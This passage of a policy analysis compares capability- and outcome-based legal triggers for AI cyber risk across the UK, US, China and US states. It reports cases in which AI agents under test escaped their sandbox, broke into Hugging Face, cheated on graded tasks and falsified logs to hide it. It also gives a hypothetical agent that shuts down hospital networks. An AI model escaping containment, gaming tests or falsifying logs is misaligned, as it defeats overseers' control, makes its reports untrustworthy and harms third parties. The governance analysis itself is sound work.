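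Prime Minister Andy Burnham emphasised international agreement more when he appeared before senior MPs at the end of November. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek agreement on four "guardrails" while the UK leads the G20 group of large economies next year. One is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. For now, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

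### Should access stay voluntary?

Voluntary testing has been quick to set up. The government published AISI's founding paper within weeks of announcing the institute. The cyber bill has moved more slowly. MPs held its second reading, their first full debate on it, on January 6, 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, 2026), and peers were still considering amendments in late October. If the January bill had included a hacking score, the pace of improvement AISI has measured could have made that score out of date before the bill became law.

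Cooperation also helps testers, who learn more when a developer's engineers explain how a model works and switch off its safeguards for the test. A company that feared a penalty might give AISI only what the law required.

Smith adds that regulation can keep useful models out of the country. She cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. British companies would suffer if they could not use the best models to repair their software. But the UK had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7 percent. The figures do not measure how many delays a testing requirement would add.

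AISI can lose access to frontier models even when developers are willing to cooperate, so it cannot rely on their goodwill alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing these models. AISI resumed testing by October 12, after the UK government worked with developers and US officials, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

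A British statute would not necessarily have prevented this. If US law forbade Anthropic to share a model and UK law required it to, the company would almost certainly follow US law. The UK could then bar it from selling the model in Britain, but that would also deprive British hospitals and banks of a defensive tool. A statute would be more useful against a developer that could take part but preferred not to. Narayan named three companies that give early access, and there are more than three leading developers.

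A duty to provide access does not need a legal definition of dangerous hacking ability, since the purpose of the test is to find out what the model can do. The argument that a definition would soon be out of date is weakened by combining two separate questions, access and the power to stop a release. Parliament could apply the duty to developers above a certain size or models above a computing threshold, and let AISI change its tests as models improve. The three companies that already cooperate would have little extra to do.

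A power to stop a release needs a standard, because ministers could otherwise block a model for almost any reason. At present, if AISI found that a model could cripple a well-defended hospital network and the developer disagreed, AISI could publish a warning but not delay the release. The committee is right that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide how much of this risk the public has to accept. A temporary power to suspend a release over a serious and foreseeable risk, with a quick appeal to a court, would be easier to defend than a fixed score. Ministers would have to use this power before an open-weight model is released, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards.

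## Shared references: the International AI Safety Report and work between governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also runs much of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments with very different rules on cyberattack nominate experts to advise on the report, so it is the closest they have to a shared factual starting point. These governments have also signed a summit declaration and run joint tests, and the US and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

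### How experts and governments produce the report

The governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Clare, one of its lead writers, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI but agreed on little of the technical facts. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says the UK government commissioned the report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, chairs it.

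The first full edition came out in January 2025. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response, says that 96 experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. It objects that the report concentrates on technical ways of reducing risk.

The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026 and lists panel members from 29 countries and the same three organisations. More than 30 people wrote the text. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then companies, civil society groups, the panel and a group of senior researchers reviewed a full draft. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to take up, so no government could veto a finding.

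China and the UK both nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed when it came out. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. Besides the government's nominee, Chinese contributors included a writer from Concordia AI and two senior advisers from Tsinghua University.

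Joining the panel commits a government to little. Members give only technical feedback, the panel endorses no policy, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. China's participation therefore does not show that its government accepts the cyber findings. The American refusal is equally weak evidence that the US government rejects them, since President Trump signed an order about models' hacking ability four months later.

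### The cyber findings of October 2025

The series issues shorter updates between full editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, October 2025), reviews cyber evidence that had appeared since the January edition.

Their most confident statement came from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attacks more effective and efficient. The centre uses that phrase for a probability of 95 to 100 percent. But the forecast doesn't specify the size of the increase, so it would be correct whether AI made attackers 2 percent or 200 percent more efficient.

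The update also drew on a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems searched for flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. One system found 77 percent of the planted flaws and repaired 61 percent, though the ability to repair flaws would not help an attacker. AI companies reported that criminals and state-linked groups were already using their models to analyse published flaws and write hacking tools. Europol, the EU's police agency, had seen malicious language models on sale on the ordinary web and the dark web.

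Bengio and colleagues gave arguments on both sides of whether attackers or defenders would gain more, and left the question open. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and repair all of them. But an attacker usually has to take many steps after getting in, and the defender could notice any of them.

The International AI Safety Report was more definite about who would carry out attacks. It found that AI systems were still bad at completing a whole attack without guidance, so the main near-term threat was people using AI. California had enacted SB 53 only weeks earlier. The law generally excludes attacks that people direct, which were the more pressing danger on the evidence available that autumn.

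### The February 2026 edition

By February, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in their operations "strong". They remained uncertain whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. A rise in recorded attacks might come from AI, from better detection or from something unrelated, and incident reports rarely allow anyone to separate these. They judged AI's part in recent trends separately for different kinds of attack:

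| Kind of attack | Reported trend | AI's part, in the report's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
| Stealing data and passwords | Attempted password theft up 23%; data taken by ten major ransomware families up 92.7% | Limited, and likely secondary to other causes |
| Developing attacks | Attackers exploit newly published flaws sooner | Appears to have contributed, but likely secondary |

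AI's contribution was clearest for phishing, which needs convincing text more than technical skill. None of the US triggers fits phishing well.

Much of the evidence on attackers comes from the companies that sell the models. The series marks company sources with an asterisk, including every source cited for state-linked groups' use of AI and the source for the most striking case, an intrusion in which the attackers used a developer's models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work. Nobody else could easily have supplied this evidence, because developers can see what their customers do. But developers also have reasons to publicise some cases and not others, and they cannot observe attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

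The summary of the cyber chapter appears to merge two contests by mistake. It says an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a competition and so ranked in the top 5 percent of more than 400 "mostly human" teams. In the chapter itself, the 77 percent comes from the DARPA contest, whose finalists all used AI systems. The summary also omits that the organisers had planted the flaws. A legislator who read only the summary would get an exaggerated idea of how AI compared with human hackers.

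The chapter is otherwise cautious about test scores. One AI system placed in the top 3 percent of a hacking competition for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one. Scores can also understate the danger when a model gets stuck on a problem that a human partner would easily fix.

The International AI Safety Report again declined to predict whether attack or defence would benefit more. It said the answer would depend partly on choices about who gets access to models, what research governments fund and what standards AI products must meet. For example, hospitals and power companies hesitate to adopt AI security tools without an agreed way to check their quality, a concern that doesn't hold attackers back.

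### What later events overtook

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real-world cyberattack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish by itself. They attributed this to models issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors.

This finding held for about five months. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a practice network. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The agents were taking a hacking test in which people had told them to attack something other than Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

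These incidents strengthen the case for the state laws' autonomy provision, which looked premature in October 2025. They are weaker evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more from frontier AI, because defenders have also used it to find and repair flaws, and the incidents do not show which side finds more flaws first.

### Has the report influenced any definition?

It is hard to show that the International AI Safety Report has influenced how governments define cyberattack risk. The wording on cyberattack that Biden's order shares with the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework predates the report's first full edition, so it came from elsewhere. California and Illinois legislated later, but neither state's definition mentions the report or follows its emphasis on people who use AI to help them carry out attacks. Illinois passed its bill after the report's February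 2026 edition and kept California's wording.

The British government has the closest connection to the International AI Safety Report. AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, which he called an essential tool for policymakers, but he did not mention cyberattacks. His government had no statutory definition of cyberattack risk that the findings could influence.

The legal texts don't mention the report, but this is only weak evidence that lawmakers ignored it. Definitions seldom cite evidence, and officials may well have used the report in unpublished briefings. Still, the report would have given drafters a good description of how attackers use AI but no suggestion about where to draw a legal line.

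### Why it sets no threshold

Bengio and colleagues say they make no specific policy recommendations. This probably helps keep governments with opposed policies on the same panel. It is also justified in principle, because evidence alone may not settle a policy choice. Suppose scientists could show that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack from 1 to 2 percent, adding an expected loss of $10 million a year, and that hospitals and banks would save $30 million a year by using the model to repair their software. A government might allow the release, or it might refuse because the people who would suffer in a disaster are not the people who would save money.

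The evidence is also not nearly that precise. The International AI Safety Report could not establish whether AI had increased the number of attacks, let alone estimate the effect of one model. And a threshold in a yearly report would have gone out of date quickly, as the finding on autonomous attacks did.

The report could still help drafters define "cyberattack", which SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave undefined. The 2026 edition divides an attack into stages: finding a target and its weaknesses, preparing and launching the attack, keeping access, and stealing data or destroying systems. A legislature could use these stages to specify whether scanning a stranger's network counts as a cyberattack, or whether a model must get inside and do damage.

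### From Bletchley to joint tests

In the Bletchley Declaration, signed at the 2023 summit, 28 countries, including China and the US, recognised particular safety risks from the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. These include misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. "Cybersecurity" could mean attacks by a model, with its help or against it, and the declaration sets no harm threshold for cyber risks.

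At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The signatories included Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks. SB 53 later required large developers to have such frameworks but, like the Seoul commitments, did not define what level of hacking ability is intolerable.

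Government testers have worked together more closely on methods. In November 2024, the British and American institutes helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes, which China did not join. Members ran joint tests of AI agents in 2025, mainly to find out how to test agents consistently. The UK led a set of cybersecurity tasks in those tests. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two governments can use such work to check whether their scores are comparable, but it does not oblige either of them to act on a score.

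Larger meetings have also become more common. Brookings (2026) reports that within about six weeks in mid-2026, G7 leaders met AI executives in France and all 193 UN member states held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The UN also has a scientific panel on AI, and the International AI Safety Report narrowed its second edition to risks at the frontier partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

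### The US-China incident channel

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from a 2023 meeting between American and Chinese leaders near San Francisco. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to four participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". But in Peru in November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

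The Trump administration showed little interest until Mythos appeared in April 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm about the model had revived the idea, so its hacking ability prompted interest that general warnings had not. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) confirms that the two presidents agreed in May on a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out chip export controls, which had derailed the talks in Switzerland.

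Washington announced the agreement on September 25 and Beijing the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Both governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither passage defines an incident.

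Experts who spoke to VOA had different ideas of what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger seems more workable because agents may soon break into minor websites every day, and constant alerts would be of little use in a crisis. Triolo's, however, would give a warning before anyone is hurt.

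Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, because the other side might otherwise mistake it for an act of war, but almost no reason to report its own hackers. Because the channel is for incidents rather than capabilities, it would not by itself oblige the United States to tell China about another model like Mythos.

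Triolo pointed out that each government first needs a domestic system that requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The existing rules fit together badly. Suppose an American developer's agent, acting without instructions, breaks into a Chinese delivery company and does $50 million of damage. The delivery company would have four hours to tell the Chinese authorities, because the loss is far above China's highest threshold. Illinois's law, which takes effect in January, would probably not require the developer to report anything, since nobody was hurt and the damage is under $1 billion. The Chinese government could know about the attack before the US government knew that an American model was responsible. The FRONTIER Act would narrow this gap by requiring developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours.

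Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be the most direct way to get a common measure of hacking ability, but a country that explained its best cyber tests would also reveal what it can detect. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

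Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As of early December, neither government appears to have published a threshold for using the channel.

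## Capability and outcome triggers applied to the same cases

The United States and China have not agreed which AI incidents deserve a warning, and the rules within each country would also treat the same attack differently. Three hypothetical cases show how, assuming every rule is in force, including Biden's revoked order and the pending FRONTIER Act. In each case, the model has 400 billion parameters and took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Its developer earns $20 billion a year and has spent $15 billion on AI over three years, which makes the developer large enough for every duty to apply.

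A developer may have to look for a risk before anything goes wrong, or report harm after it happens. The US outcome-based triggers set thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds mostly apply to the risk of harm rather than harm that has already happened, so a model can pose a catastrophic risk without having hurt anyone. An attack that kills people can still fall below the thresholds.

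### A strong attacker in defenders' hands

A model completes a 32-step attack on a practice network in 8 of 10 attempts, and it finds and exploits previously unknown flaws in 14 of 20 unrelated programs. Its developer releases the model only to 40 hospitals, banks and software companies that the developer has vetted and bound to confidentiality. Nobody has used the model in a real attack.

The definition in the Biden White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers this model. The model can both find flaws and exploit them, and the 14 programs are decent evidence of breadth. Technical safeguards don't exempt a model from the definition, so a short customer list probably wouldn't either. The developer would have to report the model's training and share its hacking test results.

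Under the June 2026 order, the model is covered if it passes the NSA's secret threshold. The 40 organisations would probably be "trusted partners", so the government would have its 30 days of access before they got the model. If each organisation would have found five serious flaws a week in its own systems, a full 30-day wait would leave about 860 flaws undiscovered for up to a month longer. Giving the government access is voluntary, so the developer could decline.

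Under the Illinois proposal, the developer must judge whether there is a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophic attack without human supervision. The developer can't decide this from test scores alone. Vetting customers lowers the risk but does not remove it, because the definition also covers models that the developer only stores or uses internally.

The release to 40 defenders still counts as a deployment because they will be using the model on their own systems, not mainly evaluating it. The Illinois act therefore requires the developer to publish a transparency report, though the developer may redact it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would also have to consider whether the model could help with cyber weapons, but it could send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publication.

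China's framework lists cyberattack misuse as a risk but imposes no duty. Its grading method might put this model in a high category because hospitals and banks use it, even though they use it for defence. In the UK, AISI could test the model if the developer agreed.

### Ransomware that costs $3 billion

A gang with an ordinary paid account uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a program that companies use to manage their computers remotely. The model writes an exploit and new software that locks files. Gang members choose the victims and approve each step. Over one weekend they lock the files of 6,000 firms, which lose an average of $500,000 each, or $3 billion in total.

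Biden's definition depends on what the model could do before the attack. The model found and exploited a flaw in only one program, so it is debatable whether it could attack a "wide range" of targets, though the 6,000 victims support the argument that it could. The attack would not create a new reporting duty. Under the June 2026 order, the developer's position again depends on the secret threshold, while federal prosecutors would prioritize pursuing the gang.

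The Illinois definition leaves out the attack because people supervised it throughout, so the developer did not have to assess this risk beforehand and does not have to report the harm.

The FRONTIER Act covers the attack if the file-locking software is a "cyber weapon", the model's help was not publicly available, and the weekend counts as a single incident. The weekend probably does count as one, since the gang used one flaw and one piece of software. If the gang had attacked 50 firms a day for four months, the single-incident requirement might have excluded the whole campaign.

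China's framework includes the attack whatever its size. But if the victims were Chinese, most might not have to report it under China's separate incident rules. Those rules require a firm to report a financial loss alone only if it reaches 5 million yuan, and $500,000 is about 3.5 million yuan. A firm with that loss would have to report only if a data leak or an outage met another threshold. In the UK, prosecutors could charge the gang, but the developer would have no duty to report the attack.

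### Five deaths in three hospitals

A delivery company tells an agent to find a missing shipment of medical supplies and leaves it running overnight. The agent finds a password in a public file and uses it to enter a network that three hospitals share. It changes settings there and shuts the network down for 36 hours. Five patients die because the outage delays their treatment, and the hospitals lose $40 million.

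The attack took almost no hacking skill, so it is poor evidence that the model meets Biden's definition or the NSA's threshold, although other tests might show that it does. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to report anyway because of the computing power it used. The June order's section on prosecutions fits this case poorly because nobody intended the break-in.

The incident is also too small to count as a catastrophe under the Illinois definition. At the same number of deaths per hospital, an attack would have to disable 31 hospitals before deaths alone exceeded 50. A developer therefore has to consider whether the same failure could spread that far, but does not have to assess an attack that would stop at three hospitals.

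The developer would probably still have to report the deaths within 72 hours, because Illinois separately counts a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a critical safety incident. The act does not define "loss of control", so the developer could argue that it was able to shut the agent down all along and that only the delivery company lost track of it. That argument would be risky with five people dead. The developer's duty is clearer in one respect under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, which would require a report of any loss of control even if all the patients survived.

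If the hospitals were in China and their network counted as critical information infrastructure, an outage of more than six hours would put the incident in the top grade. The five deaths would not affect the grade. The emergency controls that China's framework recommends might have stopped the agent, but only if someone had been monitoring it. In the UK, the hospitals might have to report the outage under the cyber bill, but the agent's developer would not have to.

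| Rule | Model for defenders | Ransomware: beforehand | Ransomware: afterwards | Hospitals: beforehand | Hospitals: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Covered; developer shares test results | Probably covered; developer shares test results | No incident report | Capability unclear; computing power still requires reports | No incident report |
| June 2026 order | Covered if above the secret threshold; access voluntary | Same | No duty on the developer; gang a priority for prosecutors | Covered only if above the secret threshold | No duty on the developer |
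| Illinois SB 315 | Must assess the risk of a catastrophic unsupervised attack | Need not assess | Not reportable | Must assess a larger version | Probably reportable within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Must assess; may delay publication | Must assess if the code is a cyber weapon | Reportable on the same condition, if a single incident | Must assess a larger version | Reportable within 72 hours, even without deaths |
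| China's framework | Listed risk; guidance only | Listed risk; guidance only | Provider should report promptly | Loss of control listed; guidance only | Provider should report promptly |
| UK practice | Voluntary test | Voluntary test | No duty on the developer | Voluntary test | No duty on the developer |

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got out and entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. They ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data while looking for solutions to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the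 intrusion on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call the incident the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. They distinguish it from a 2025 Chinese espionage campaign in which Anthropic's Claude did most of the work but people directed it.

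Of the three state laws with the shared definition, only California's was in force. New York's and Illinois's do not take effect until January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency services office said at a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the duty to report was doubtful. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm that did not occur here. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires materially increased catastrophic risk and exempts tests of deception. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, not of deception, so the exemption probably did not apply. But in July, when the paper was written, the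 public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest element to prove.

The case for filing a report became stronger when Reuters later reported that the agents had falsified logs, which looks like deception. The last element concerns the risk of a future disaster rather than damage already done, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Snow's conclusion is defensible, but a court could reasonably have disagreed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

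The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have required a report, because losing control of a model is enough to trigger one. If the deadline ran from July 20, OpenAI would have had until July 23 to report. But in late May, an internal team had already seen agents communicating improperly and reaching the internet without permission. If that was a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it about six weeks before the break-in. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that the May behavior didn't qualify. The independent review would not settle this, because OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

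Illinois's pending SB 3261 falls between a capability trigger and an outcome trigger. It would require a report when a loss of control demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, whether or not the model deceived anyone.

Biden's definition would probably have covered the research model, and OpenAI would have had to share the results of its hacking tests, but Biden's order did not require incident reports. The June 2026 order was of little use here because, under the Federal Register text, the government's access depends on a planned release to trusted partners, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model publicly. Covino and his co-authors want the government to clarify that the framework applies as soon as a developer uses a model internally.

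The main US hacking law also fits poorly, because no one at OpenAI intended the attack. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence may fit better, since OpenAI chose to disable safeguards. A negligence claim could compensate Hugging Face, but it would not require OpenAI to report the attack to the government.

### The case for triggers based on capability

The argument for a capability-based trigger has three premises:

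1. A model's ability to attack exists before the attack does.
2. A test can measure that ability.
3. The duty is worth its cost even when the model is in good hands.

The first premise is mostly right, and it is the main reason to prefer capability triggers. A government that had known how well the model in the ransomware case could hack might have warned companies or asked the developer for better safeguards. However, the hospital agent needed very little hacking ability. A capability threshold high enough to exclude ordinary models would miss an agent that does serious damage with a leaked password.

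The Hugging Face intrusion casts doubt on the second premise. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved correctly. Most of the agents had worked out an expected answer by cheating, and OpenAI's grading program did not check how they got it. If agents had cheated on all 198 tasks and nobody had noticed, the score could have risen by 22 percentage points without any improvement in the skill the test was meant to measure. The cheating revealed a great deal about the agents' real hacking ability, but the score would not have shown it.

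Testing can also cause the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what its models could do, which makes sense in a capability test. A law that required more such tests would therefore have to set security standards for the places where developers run them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what the developer has to do. If the developer of the model for defenders only has to send the government its results, the burden is small. If it has to wait 30 days before release, hundreds of flaws may go unrepaired in the meantime. The fact that capability-based triggers inevitably include defensive tools is therefore a strong objection to delaying a release but a weak one to requiring notice.

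### The case for triggers based on outcomes

A good argument for an outcome-based trigger is that it matches the law's purpose of preventing deaths and large losses, so developers have no reason to worry about a skill that hurts nobody. But it also requires a developer to estimate how much its model would contribute to a disaster and how large the disaster would be.

In the ransomware case, the model's contribution is uncertain because nobody can observe how many firms the gang would have locked without it. If the gang would have locked 4,500 firms, the model added 1,500 victims and $750 million in losses. If it would have locked only 3,500, the model added 2,500 victims and $1.25 billion. The FRONTIER Act probably avoids part of this problem, because its wording seems to apply the $1 billion threshold to the whole loss rather than the model's share. Someone would still have to decide whether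 the model's contribution was "material".

Two developers could also honestly reach very different estimates of likelihood from the same test results. One might put the yearly chance of a $2 billion unsupervised attack at 1 in 1,000, for an expected loss of $2 million, while the other might put it at 1 in 50, for an expected loss of $40 million.

The size of the harm is easier to establish afterwards, but counting the losses takes time. Three days after the ransomware attack, victims might have counted only $400 million in losses, and the total might not pass $1 billion for two months. A developer that waited for the total before reporting would tell the government little that had not already been in the news. Arnold and Llerena make a similar objection to laws that mostly require reports of massive harm. They argue that the purpose of a report is to find out how serious an event was, so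 the law should not require a developer to know this before reporting.

Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Her warning is a good reason not to build a licensing system around that one event. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a short, confidential report, which would help officials separate the facts from the hype.

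### Combining the triggers

A hybrid rule can use different triggers for different duties. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broad trigger for light reporting duties and narrower ones for more burdensome disclosures. They would base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as cyber, or reveals a safety or security failure. Loss of control would be sufficient but not necessary for reporting.

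Under such a rule, the developer of the model for defenders would send the government its test results and release the model on time. The hospital deaths and the Hugging Face intrusion would both require reports, however much damage they did. To halt a model, a regulator would still have to show a serious risk of large-scale harm. This seems better than using either trigger alone, because stopping a release can do enough damage that the government should have to explain what disaster it expects to prevent.

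The main weakness of a hybrid is that developers might avoid looking for capabilities they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company's reporting duty depends on its risk assessments and the law sets no minimum for them, the company has a reason to skip them or do them badly. A legislature would therefore have to require every covered developer to run some tests of its models' hacking ability. Periodic reports would also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release.

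South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a simpler trigger. Its safety duties for the most powerful systems depend on the computation used in training, not on hacking ability or an amount of harm. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

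All three invented models would exceed that number, so a Korean regulator could require the developer to manage risks without first deciding whether the gang's software was a weapon or whether anyone was supervising the hospital agent. But a general duty to assess risk lets the developer largely decide how seriously to take hacking. Computing power works better as a first step, combined with required hacking tests. The law could then let a regulator add a smaller model if a test shows that it is unusually good at hacking.
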